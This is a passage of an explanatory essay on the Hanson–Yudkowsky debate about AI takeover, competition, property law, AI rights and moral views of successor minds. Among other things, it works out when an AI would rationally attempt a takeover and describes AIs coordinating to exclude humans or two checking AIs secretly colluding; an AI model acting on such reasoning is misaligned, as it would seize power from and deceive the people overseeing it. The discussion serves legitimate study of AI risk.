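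So far this was a dispute about which mistake would do more harm. Talk of taking over the world makes enemies needlessly if Hanson's forecast is right, but if Yudkowsky's is right, refusing to plan leaves the outcome to whoever takes over first.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Yudkowsky went further in the same post and wrote that a future without a singleton was the one he found "obviously abhorrent". He expected rival powers to spend vast resources on defence and deterrence. He also took from Hanson the idea that they would race one another for the stars, and expected this to continue until nearly all of them had become creatures that did little except spread.

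In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who send out "seeds" to settle "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands builds up a colony, which launches more seeds. He assumed that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one belongs to whoever arrives first.

Suppose the colonies at the front each launch a thousand seeds, and two survive to found new colonies. Some of their descendants can then launch earlier or fly faster. They lose more seeds, but as long as at least one in a thousand survives, they keep up their numbers and pull ahead of the others. Competition keeps pushing up the speed until only one seed per colony survives on average. All the growth at each oasis then goes into replacing seeds that died in space.

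A colony at the front would also devote much of its resources to tougher seeds. In one version of the model, it would give up a trillion ordinary seeds for a million that resist damage twice as well. Any group that stops to build something lasting falls behind. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched.

In 1998 Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Ten years later he applied the same reasoning to our descendants. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) describes colonists a million years from now whose lives are as hard as those of wild animals and of most people in history. But Hanson thought they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in such lives.

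Hanson wrote that he was neither praising this future nor warning against it, and that whether it attracted or repelled him would depend on the realistic alternatives. Yudkowsky called it "a vision of futility", because people could have filled those galaxies with happy and safe minds.

Yudkowsky also treated the race as more certain than Hanson did. Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. The waste might be smaller than Yudkowsky feared, because the front uses up only resources that can support rapid growth. Hanson pointed out that a few colonists who stayed behind could fill the regions the front had passed through with lively settlements. But he expected their behavior to depend on arbitrary habits inherited from the colonists at the front, which would not much reassure someone who thinks that most possible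 values lead to worthless futures.

*Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives another reason for doubt. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If seeds can travel very long distances, there are few generations. If one way of colonising leaves 10 percent more descendants per generation than another, it outnumbers the other by nearly 14,000 to one after a hundred generations, but by only 1.6 to one after five.

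If Hanson's assumptions hold, his model supports Yudkowsky on one important point, that coordination has to come early. While the economy around Earth is still growing fast, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, these reprisals become harder, and this is also when colonists in Hanson's model have a reason to leave. In a March 1998 mailing list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson had explained that if property rights slowed the settlers who obeyed them, the resources needed to catch someone who slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

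Yudkowsky's other reason for wanting a singleton was to prevent cruelty. He imagined a serial killer's descendant who owns a computer the size of a solar system, holds a septillion captive minds in it and can defend it against anyone who tries to rescue them. This scenario is harder to dismiss because Hanson assumed in his 2008 chapter that even a moderately developed colony could hold off invaders with far fewer resources than they would need to attack it. That advantage would prevent many wars, but it would also protect the torturer. Outsiders can gain some influence through trade, but not over someone who wants nothing from them.

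### Which gamblers survive

How violent open competition would be depends partly on how competitors treat risk. In "Evolved Desires", Hanson argued that selection favours logarithmic preferences. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling adds exactly as much as a halving takes away.

Suppose that a lineage often faces a gamble in which all its members share the same luck. Heads triples their numbers, and tails cuts them to a quarter. On average, each gamble multiplies their numbers by (3 + 0.25) / 2 = 1.625, but one head and one tail together leave only three quarters of the original number. A lineage that gambles twenty times and gets ten heads and ten tails shrinks to about 6 percent of its starting size, while one that always refuses stays the same size. The gambler has about one chance in four of being ahead after twenty rounds, and about one in 7,000 after a thousand.

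A creature with logarithmic preferences refuses the gamble, because log 3 + log 0.25 is below zero. Hanson expressed the general idea as a formula. If *r* is the factor by which a lineage grows in each period, its final size is the product of all the factors, so preferences about the end have to break down into a sum of preferences about each period:

U(*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ) = u(*r*₁) + u(*r*₂) + … + u(*r*ₙ)

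Hanson claimed that u comes close to a logarithm over many periods for a wide range of attitudes to the final outcome, including wanting as many copies as possible. The example shows that this is too strong. After twenty rounds, the gamblers' average size is about 16,000 times the original, because a few very lucky lineages become enormous. A creature that cares only about the average should therefore gamble every time. His claim about selection is more accurate, since after enough shared gambles the creatures that refused will almost certainly outnumber those that accepted.

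Shulman objected that resources are finite, so the enormous wins could not occur. A creature that simply wanted as much as possible would turn bold when it reached its last gamble, and he thought a war for the solar system might be that gamble. Hanson replied that a lineage could go extinct in many other ways over the next trillion years, and that creatures could not have evolved to treat a final battle differently, because none of their ancestors had lived through one.

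If each member of the lineage tosses its own coin instead, the wins and losses average out, and a lineage of a million grows by about 1.6 times every round. This is why Hanson could expect the same colonists to throw away 999 seeds in every thousand but avoid a war that might destroy them all. If he was right, open competition would be harsh but not especially prone to war.

The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's choice between 10 and 1,000. Suppose that an AI that tries to take over and fails is left with 1 unit. An AI that simply wants as many units as possible should make the attempt if its chance of success is above about 0.9 percent, but one with logarithmic preferences should wait until its chance is better than one in three. However, an AI that people had just built would have no long history of shared gambles, so it would be cautious only if its builders or its training happened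 to make it so.

### A constitution for uploads

Yudkowsky had a plan in case Hanson was right about takeoff. If no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he wanted ems, which he called uploads, to set up a central "operating system" for the world. It would have a constitution and be controlled by majority vote. Its main purpose would be to keep the ems' descendants from having to burn the cosmic commons.

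Yudkowsky's wish for central control therefore did not depend on his forecast of a foom. He asked for "certain stable global properties", enough to prevent the race for the stars, the frontier life Hanson described and the torture of captive minds. This was a weaker requirement than a single ruler.

Voting would be a problem under this plan because ems can copy themselves. If every copy had a vote, the group that copied itself fastest would win elections, and the competition the constitution was supposed to end would continue under it. Giving one vote to each original person would prevent this, but a small minority would then rule an enormous population of copies. Yudkowsky described the plan in a sentence or two, and Hanson did not take it up.

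### Fairness and the ring of power

Yudkowsky's answer to the danger of a race was coherent extrapolated volition, which he recommended for a practical reason in the comments on "Total Tech Wars". If one team builds an AI to bring about libertarianism and another builds one for social democracy, each has a reason to beat the other. If both instruct their AI to work out what people in general would want, they can cooperate, because it doesn't matter which team finishes first.

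This would help only teams that trust each other. A rival has to believe that the builders gave the AI that instruction and were skilled enough to make it work. Yudkowsky thought that most projects would fail to make it work. He mentioned binding agreements that rivals might enforce by inspecting each other's source code, but did not develop the idea.

Hanson objected that the plan still expressed Yudkowsky's own love. He compared it to a man who can love Suzy, or kind and funny women, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects. The last is more abstract, but it is still the man's preference. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning would make George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. The word "tyrant" loses its meaning if it covers people who give power away. But even if the builders are fair, whether other people see the attempt to carry out the plan as an act of war depends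 on what they believe about the builders.

On 15 December Yudkowsky asked Hanson more directly what he would do "so as to not take over the world" if someone handed him unlimited power. Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing would still be a choice to leave the sick sick and the poor poor. Hanson could not say that he had to restrain his enemies, since with unlimited power nothing is necessary. Creating more people would be an incomplete answer, because he could always create more and would still have to say what makes a single life worth living.

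Hanson answered with a fantasy scene. A ring of power lies on a pedestal, a dozen people of all races stand around it, and whoever takes it becomes invincible. If they could not reach a deal and someone was about to seize the ring, Hanson would try to take it if he thought he would use it better than that person, knowing that the others might kill him before he got there. Once he had it, he would think very carefully, decide whom to ask for advice, and listen.

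Yudkowsky called this an evasion, since he had not asked whether Hanson would take the ring. He asked what Hanson would advise if the economist Tyler Cowen had it. Hanson again advised making no sudden moves and thinking carefully. He said he didn't know what he would conclude, and that working it out in advance would take a lot of effort for a situation he considered unlikely.

The exchange shows that Hanson did not object to concentrated power in all circumstances. He didn't say he would destroy the ring or use it to restore competition. His plan to think for a long time and take advice even resembles coherent extrapolated volition, except that he would choose the advisers. The two differed more over how much of this thinking people should do beforehand. Yudkowsky expected an AI to put whatever values it had into effect before anyone could reflect, so he wanted the thinking done first.

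### Losing influence without a takeover

Open competition could harm people long before anyone reaches another star. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its economy, culture and governments without an AI seizing power or a sudden jump in AI ability.

They thought these systems serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence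 laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the change.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if, for example, the economy grows twentyfold while the share that people own or receive falls to a tenth. People are then twice as rich as before but direct only 10 percent of what the economy does. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI businesses outbid people for things that cannot grow twentyfold, such as land. People might then struggle to afford food and housing even if courts protected their savings.

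Hanson could accept much of this as a forecast. In *The Age of Em* he had described wages falling to the cost of running a copy. Kulveit and colleagues cited the book on how easily machines can multiply, but they regarded even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. By 2023 Hanson was calling AIs our descendants. On that view, much of the wealth that people lost would go to their heirs, and it would matter less that biological humans no longer controlled it. The two sides could therefore agree on the figures and still disagree about how much had been lost.

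*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people who saw their influence shrinking might stop or slow the process while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the pressure comes from several directions at once, so a government trying to protect jobs would face companies and voters whom AI had already influenced.

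Competition may also produce a singleton run by people. In 2008 Shulman pointed out a problem with Hanson's hope that biological humans would live on their investments among ems. The humans' wealth would be safe only if the ems were obedient, but a government or company with enough obedient ems could use them to take over the world. Obedient AI poses the same problem. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse, but would need far fewer of them if AI systems did their work and obeyed only the leader.

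This danger affects Yudkowsky's remedy as well as Hanson's forecast. An authority strong enough to stop companies from replacing people would probably rely on AI for its own policing, tax collection and administration. Like the companies, it would then need people less, so it would have less reason to obey any constitution its citizens had given it.

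## Would law and property protect people whose successors do not share their values?

Hanson thought law and property would probably protect people, because AIs would need both to deal with one another and would not want to damage them just to rob a few people. Yudkowsky thought powerful AIs could agree to exclude people from the rules and still follow the rules among themselves. There are historical examples for both views, since rulers have sometimes respected the property of weak groups and sometimes taken it.

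### A country to retire in

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in future. Most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop around the same time accepted powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots had the right values.

Hanson thought both groups should worry about law rather than values. In *Prefer Law to Values* he compared the choice to moving abroad. People would want a country where they had friends, goods were cheap and theft was unlikely, and hardly anyone would choose one by how its people answer surveys about values. Retirees would care less whether anyone there wanted their skills, but would still want their savings to be safe. Hanson expected us to be like those retirees once robots are vastly more capable than people. If robots settle disputes with us by the same law they use among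 themselves, he argued, our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place from which to watch a very strange world.

In "Two Visions of Heritage", part of the 2008 debate, Hanson expected some people to live on into later ages as unproductive "ancients". Their descendants would probably enforce limited rights, such as to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. A tiny share of the economy would be plenty for the ancients. If the economy grew a millionfold and they kept one part in a hundred thousand, they would have ten times the income of the whole world today.

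Hanson wrote in "Wrapping Up" that the bonds people evolved to keep the peace in small groups do little among millions. Strangers cooperate, in his view, because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys the resources they would be fighting over, and because institutions enforce deals. None of this requires them to want the same things. In April 2010, answering the philosopher David Chalmers in "Seek Peace, Not Values", he added that similar tastes can make matters worse. Rich neighbours who share your love of sea views will outbid you for a house on the coast, but if they prefer mountains you can probably keep it.

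Hanson wanted the law to cover the making of AIs too. He thought AI developers, like pit bull owners, should have to show that they could pay for the harm their creations might do, perhaps through insurance. Insurers would then test the AIs and slow development where they saw danger. Rival projects could also buy shares in each other, so that the losers would share in the winner's success. He got this idea from *Imperial*, a board game in which the players are bankers who invest in the countries fighting the First World War.

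Hanson himself saw that the main weakness is that developers may overestimate their control over their creations. Insurance also cannot help after a disaster that destroys the insurer, and Yudkowsky had that kind of disaster in mind.

### Honour among selfish minds

Yudkowsky replied that people keep agreements partly because evolution gave them a sense of honour and group loyalty. If everyone were truly selfish, he thought, the economy would fall apart or need vastly more policing. He pointed to failed states where police stop buses and take bribes from the passengers. Truly selfish police, he argued, would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies unless they expected to collect more bribes later. He thought AIs with no built-in concern for people would find it easy and very profitable to exclude the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" from the system.

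Hanson answered in "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", whose title uses economists' name for the selfish, rational person in their models. Economists have long studied such agents, and Hanson thought they would need to spend somewhat more on policing but could run a global economy perfectly well. He guessed that this disagreement was why Yudkowsky feared a foom even if many AIs shared in it.

Yudkowsky confirmed that he feared a shared foom because the AIs "would have no trouble coordinating" to exclude people from their legal systems. He explained that his remark about selfishness applied to humans, who cannot monitor everyone who might cheat them, whereas an AI could watch all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code. He therefore did not doubt that selfish AIs could have a working economy. He and Hanson disagreed about whether its laws would still protect people.

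Hanson's own post gives Yudkowsky some support, because it suggests that AIs might show one another the insides of their minds to prove that they are honest or will keep a promise. People cannot do this, and could not reliably check an AI that did. Yudkowsky later built on the same idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He expected that in a world of humans and twenty superintelligences with different goals, the superintelligences would cooperate with each other and not with us, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Even two AIs set to check each other's work might secretly agree to share the universe.

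### What theft would cost the thieves

A LessWrong post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, tests Hanson's claim by asking which forces that uphold law would work on any kind of mind, and it identifies two. First, people who want to rob a minority have to recruit allies who together hold most of the power, and anyone they approach may report them. Second, those who join in help set a precedent that could make them the next victims. Compassion and conformity also protect weak groups today, but AIs might have neither.

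The post's argument is reassuring only if there are many powerful AIs and no obvious line between people and AIs. An AI stronger than all the others combined would not need allies. If everyone can see a line between people and AIs, each plotter expects the others to join and has little fear of being robbed next. The writer therefore recommended many kinds of robots, including mixtures of robot and human, all under the same laws. Hanson had similarly advised in 2010 that people and robots should live intermingled and use the same institutions.

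The fear of setting a precedent protects people surprisingly well when they own very little. If people hold a billionth of all wealth, robbing them makes the AIs only about a billionth richer. An AI that saw even a two-in-a-billion chance of losing everything as a result should leave them alone. Yudkowsky is right only if that chance is practically zero.

He and Soares argued that it would be, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement to their book. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn does not conclude that the man is a thief. Similarly, AIs could respect each other's property and ignore people's without contradiction. The comparison is imperfect because hens have never had a legal right to their eggs, whereas people would hold titles under the law that AIs took over, so an AI that ignored those titles would be breaking an existing rule. But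 a rule that excluded people would be just as easy to state, and AIs that could verify each other's promises might trust one another not to exclude other AIs next.

A harder problem for Hanson is that people today own nearly everything, not a billionth of it. If they own the AIs, they will receive nearly all the income the AIs produce. Hanson did not expect that to last. He wrote that a legal system which gave most future income to a few ancients "would also not be enforced", just as nobody lets a few companies charge for the use of every word. Yudkowsky asked him to explain, step by step, how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a system. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.

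His two forecasts are consistent if AIs weigh the gains from a seizure against the damage to their own institutions, because they would then overturn a large claim and tolerate a small one. But people's property would then be secure only after they had lost most of it, or after AIs had earned so much that it hardly mattered. AIs that had already rewritten the law at people's expense would also know how to do it again.

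In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson later recommended strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. He argued that if these were tied closely enough to the rest of contract law, our descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining every other contract. He accepted that this might not work in every scenario, but thought it far easier than proving that an AI and all its successors would always have good values.

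One of his readers imagined how AIs could ruin the retirees without breaking any contract. Trillions of AIs might vote to remove oxygen from the air because it rusts metal, and to give existing people who need it a lifelong subsidy. High inflation could also wipe out everyone's savings.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* attacks a cruder argument, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, and Arnault will not give a stranger 77 dollars just because he can afford it. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on an AI's generosity, but Hanson relied on enforcement. Arnault does pay 77-dollar bills, because a court could make him. The two men disagree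 about whether anyone could enforce a debt against a superintelligence.

### Merchants and settlers

The Portuguese Inquisition robbed a minority and damaged the economy. It concentrated on rich merchants whom it accused of secretly practising Judaism, took everything they owned and used the money to find more victims. Lenders could not recover their money from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Hanson expected this kind of wider damage to deter AIs, but it did not deter the Inquisition, probably because other people bore most of the cost.

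*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites this case and research on India that found less religious violence today in cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In those cities, each group had something the other wanted to buy.

Yudkowsky's example is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans took Native Americans' land instead of simply trading with them, and he pointed out that nothing in economics guarantees that people's labour is worth more than the land they live on. The settlers still upheld property law among themselves. This is the closest historical match to what he expects of AIs, because the gap in power was large and the line between the two groups was clear. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) discussed the similar case of British settlers and the Tasmanians.

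Guive Assadi, the guest in that interview, defends a modern version of Hanson's argument. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argued that if AIs own property under the same law as people, they will not want to undermine that law, because they could be the next to lose their property. He pointed out that the Soviet Union came to accept limited property rights after trying to do without them, and that Cambodia's attempt to abolish property in the 1970s ended in disaster. These cases are good evidence that a complex economy needs secure property, but weaker evidence that everyone's property must be secure, since settler economies grew while dispossessing the original inhabitants.

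### Rights for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. At present, the company that owns an AI may delete or retrain it if it has goals the company does not want. An AI with such goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does. A promise of peace would not help, because the victims of a successful attack would have no court in which to sue.

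Ordinary trade might protect people whose successors do not share their values, because courts can enforce small contracts one at a time. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing power. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the value of repeated trade with invented payoffs. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

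| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein acknowledged that mutual attack is still stable in this game, because neither side wants to be the only one trading. If trade is worth 6,000 in the long run, each side should trade only if it thinks there is at most a 50% chance that the other will attack. Legal rights could help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

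The model also ignores impatience. They wrote that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the traders are very patient. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, less than the attack.

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that a country can gain from trade even with a neighbour that is worse at everything. Yudkowsky gave an example in which both countries save hours of work by specialising in hot dogs or buns. But the theory assumes that the workers stay alive. When cars replaced horses, the work left for horses was not worth enough to pay for their hay.

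Salib and Goldstein largely agreed. If AIs run short of computer chips, they might pay people to look after the servers and save the chips for harder work. If they run short of energy, which people also need, they would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. An AI that could win a war with almost no losses would have little reason to trade in either case. Hanson's retirees would live off their property rather than their labour, so they depend on AIs continuing to recognise what they own.

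To keep AIs from growing that powerful, Salib and Goldstein would deny them any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. AIs might also have a duty not to buy weapons or political influence. These limits may be sensible, but they would put into law the clear division between people and AIs that Hanson and the LessWrong post wanted to blur.

### How much shared values would still matter

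Whether AIs could easily agree to exclude people is a question of fact, and it determines how much people's safety depends on what AIs want. If Hanson is right, people could live safely among AIs whose tastes they found repellent, as long as the AIs kept the law, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, people survive only if AIs want them to. Someone who changed their mind on this question could therefore worry much more or much less about AI values without changing their own.

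Even under good law, people would still lack much of what they hope for. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, agreed that we need not share other people's tastes, but argued that an AI that wanted us to be happy would be far better than one that merely traded with us. It compared having such an AI to living in a world economy devoted to pleasing you.

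Property also protects only what people own. If people held a billionth of the world's wealth, AIs would decide what to do with the rest, and Yudkowsky thought the rest would be worthless if the AIs' values had drifted. Under Hanson's contracts, older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, but they could buy only about as much influence as a billionth of the world's income would pay for.

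## Which views about morality lie behind fear or tolerance of changed values?

People who agree about what morality is can still disagree about descendants with different values. Someone who believes in objective moral truths may trust clever descendants to discover them, or may fear that the descendants will ignore them. Someone who thinks morality depends on what people care about may be calm or alarmed, depending on what they themselves care about. People's attitudes depend more on whether they expect very different minds to come to want the same things. Yudkowsky once expected this, and he became afraid when he changed his mind.

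### Five positions

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, just as the Earth's age doesn't depend on what anyone believes. To trust our descendants, a realist must also assume that clever, well-informed minds will discover the moral truth and act on it. If they do both, strange values in a cleverer descendant are a good sign, because that mind has probably corrected some of our mistakes.

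Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people. Internalists think anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to steal, while externalists think a person could believe it and not care. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argued that neither view should reassure a moral realist. If moral beliefs do motivate, people may avoid learning truths that would require them to give something up, and if they don't, a whole society could agree on the truth and ignore it. Forethought also expected that a true morality, if there is one, would strike most people as weird or even alien. A realist can therefore fear that our descendants will know what is good and do something else, or that we will force our own mistakes on them.

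Simple subjectivism is the view that one outcome is morally better than another for a given person if that person prefers it. A more careful version uses what the person would prefer after thinking for a long time with all the facts. In both versions, a change in values is an improvement or a decline only relative to people's preferences. Believing this need not make someone worry less about the future, just as a father who thinks his love for his daughter is only a fact about him does not love her any less. A subjectivist who wants there to be friendship and music in a million years should be alarmed if both are likely to disappear, while one who cares mainly about people alive now, or who enjoys the thought of endless variety, can be calm.

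Yudkowsky set out his own view in *The Meaning of Right*, posted in July 2008. On the usual reading, "right" names a particular, very complicated standard that human brains happen to carry, and the word still names that standard even if brains change. If a drug made everybody enjoy cruelty, a simple subjectivist would have to say that cruelty had become right for those people. Yudkowsky would say that cruelty was still wrong and that people had stopped caring about what is right.

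Hanson relies on an economist's working habit rather than a theory of right and wrong. He looks for arrangements that give people more of what they want, and he does not usually ask whether they ought to want it. On this approach, descendants with strange desires are new people to make deals with, which fits his preference for law over shared values. But the approach does not settle whose wants count. If only living people's wants count, a future they would hate is a serious loss, but if the wants of future minds count equally, trillions of them may outweigh us. Our choices now also partly determine which minds will exist, so each possible population would favour the future that contains it.

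| View | A reason for calm | A reason for alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, and clever minds find and follow the truth | Descendants will correct our mistakes | People may stop them from doing so |
| Realism, but clever minds may not follow the truth | Our own values may be the mistaken ones | Descendants may ignore what is good |
| Subjectivism | I may not mind what distant minds want | What I care about may disappear |
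| Yudkowsky's fixed standard | Customs can change while the standard survives | Minds without the standard will not look for it |
| Hanson's deals | Minds with different wants can still trade | People who want their values to last may have nothing to offer |

### The bet that seemed unable to lose

Yudkowsky started out as a moral realist who trusted that a superintelligence would be moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he called this younger self "Eliezer1997" and said he had wanted an argument for that belief that did not rest on intuition. One of his readers later summarised the argument. On this summary, if real moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover it. If it doesn't, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one, so nobody loses anything by building a superintelligence in either case.

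The argument leaves out a third possibility, that some things really are valuable and a superintelligence does not pursue them. In that case, building the AI could be a terrible mistake, so whether to build it depends on how likely each possibility is. This possibility does not depend on any particular theory of morality, since a realist can describe the AI as a clever mind that ignores the truth, and a subjectivist can describe it as one that wants something else.

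In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that this folly ended when he fully understood the notion of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes. Natural selection, for example, produced eyes and wings without any evaluation of whether they were worth having. A process can therefore be very good at reaching a target without being able to judge whether the target is good.

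Yudkowsky was fairly gentle about the mistake afterwards. He listed "Eliezer1996" among the people who hope that an AI, created free of flawed human masters, will arrive at virtue by itself. He thought this hope came from a better motive than the wish for a moral command that no machine could disobey, but was equally unworkable. He also wrote in *Value is Fragile* that he became less ashamed of his parochial values once he saw that the broad-minded values he was proud of came from the same human history.

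### Pebbles

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, posted on 10 August 2008, describes a species that cares only about making heaps of pebbles of the correct size. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct, but they accept 23 and 29 and reject 8 and 9. A great leader once declared 91 correct, and over some centuries the educated came to feel it wasn't. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

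The correct heap sizes are prime numbers, though Yudkowsky never says so. A heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13. The philosopher's two heaps were so persuasive because 1,957 is 19 times 103.

Some of the pebble sorters are relativists. They think opinions about heaps have wandered at random, and that each generation sees progress because it condemns past generations whose opinions differed from its own. The others believe that progress is real, and notice that cleverer and better educated societies make better heaps. When the species starts to build AI, the relativists are frightened because they expect an AI to develop its own ideas about heaps, and they want to strap bombs to the computers. The believers in progress think that any mind clever enough to be dangerous would immediately see that a heap of 8 is wrong, so they throw algorithms together at random and hope for the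 best.

The relativists are wrong about history, because there is a standard that pebble sorters have been getting better at applying. They are right about the machine, however. A superintelligence would know much better than the pebble sorters which numbers are prime, but if its builders had told it to make heaps of 91, it would go on making them. Knowing that 91 is 7 times 13 is no reason to stop unless one cares about primes. Human readers can also factor 91 without feeling any urge to scatter the pebbles.

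On Yudkowsky's view, humans would differ from descendants with drifted values in the same way they differ from the pebble sorters. The descendants need not have any false beliefs about what is right, since they could work out which acts humans would call right and not care. Yudkowsky is not an ordinary relativist, because he thinks humans and pebble sorters use "right" and "correct" to name different things and so don't disagree.

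The parable makes this look easier than it is, because being prime is an exact property. Human moral judgements may not follow any single rule, in which case two people who both reflect carefully could reach different standards and each call theirs "right".

### No argument moves every mind

Yudkowsky gave the general reason for his change of mind in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, posted on 26 June 2008. A mind is a physical system, and when it accepts an argument, something physical happens in it, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts. Somebody could build a nearly identical system in which a little grey man climbs out from under the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so this second mind rejects the argument. An argument that convinced every possible mind would need some way to overrule the little man from outside, and there is nothing outside the system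 to do it.

He thought people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost inside the machine that reads its program and can reject the unreasonable parts. A programmer can write an AI that reviews its own code, but the programmer also writes the code that does the reviewing.

The post can't refute moral realism, though some readers have since cited it as a refutation, because the same argument applies to matters of plain fact. Yudkowsky's example is a barrel from which somebody draws four red balls and one white. A mind that starts by treating every mixture of colours as equally likely should put the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind with different starting assumptions can follow the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. Some minds will never accept certain truths about the barrel, yet it still contains a definite number of red balls.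 There may likewise be moral truths that some minds will never accept.

However, a mind that keeps expecting white balls from a mostly red barrel loses its bets, whereas a mind with bad values loses nothing by having them unless other minds punish it. A world where bad predictions lead to losses will tend to be full of minds that predict well. Competition therefore gives some reason to expect that our descendants will agree with us about physics, but much less reason to expect agreement about kindness.

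In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a version of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. He argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, which does not show which agents people are likely to build. A hopeful person can accept his argument and reply that companies will train AIs on human writing and sell them to human customers, so their goals will not be a random sample of possible goals. This reply, which is close to Hanson's, defends trust in these particular descendants but gives up the idea that intelligence alone brings good values.

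### Which unaligned AIs would be good successors?

In 2018, when he also argued for a gradual takeoff, Paul Christiano asked how much difference from us a reasonable person should accept in a successor. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned future is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to produce a future worth at least 90.

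He then guessed that AIs pursuing their own goals would recover about 25 percent of the value that people lose by failing to align them, and said more thought might move this figure to zero or above 90 percent. Taken literally, the guess implies that few unaligned AIs are good successors. If none of them is worse than extinction, an average of 25 percent means that at most 28 percent of them could recover 90 percent or more of the lost value.

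Christiano thought people confuse whether an AI deserves kindness with whether it would do good things with the universe. A conscious AI might deserve protection from cruelty and still be a poor choice to run everything. He also distrusted the comparison with children that Hanson relies on. He thought AIs could just as accurately be compared with the corporations people create, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and pursuing something like profit. Companies will also be able to build AIs that are very good at evoking sympathy, so sympathy will be a poor guide.

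Still, he thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule. He would not want the people of another star system to wipe out humanity for having the wrong tastes, so he was reluctant to dismiss them for theirs. He described a deliberately strange case in which people simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation and, when it is nearly as advanced as ours, give it control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own planet and gain another, and no one would have to risk extinction. To stop selfish civilisations from exploiting generous ones, the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, the project would take ten times the resources.

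This middle position is principled because it accepts successors for a reason other than their likeness to us. But a reader objected that anyone who prefers such a civilisation to a 10 percent risk of extinction must already expect it to be decent by human standards. The golden rule is also persuasive largely when the parties are in similar positions. Evolved aliens got their values much as we got ours, but an AI that a company trains to do office work did not. Christiano concluded that people should still prefer an aligned AI, because they could decide later to hand over control, whereas a bad successor would not let them take it back.

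A reply to him, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that much of the fear comes from a stereotype of unaligned AIs as paperclip maximisers, or as minds that want random things. It cites a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence about why people are afraid. But the complaint is fair to the extent that we can learn little about the AIs companies sell from an average over all possible minds.

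### Broad-minded values are still ours

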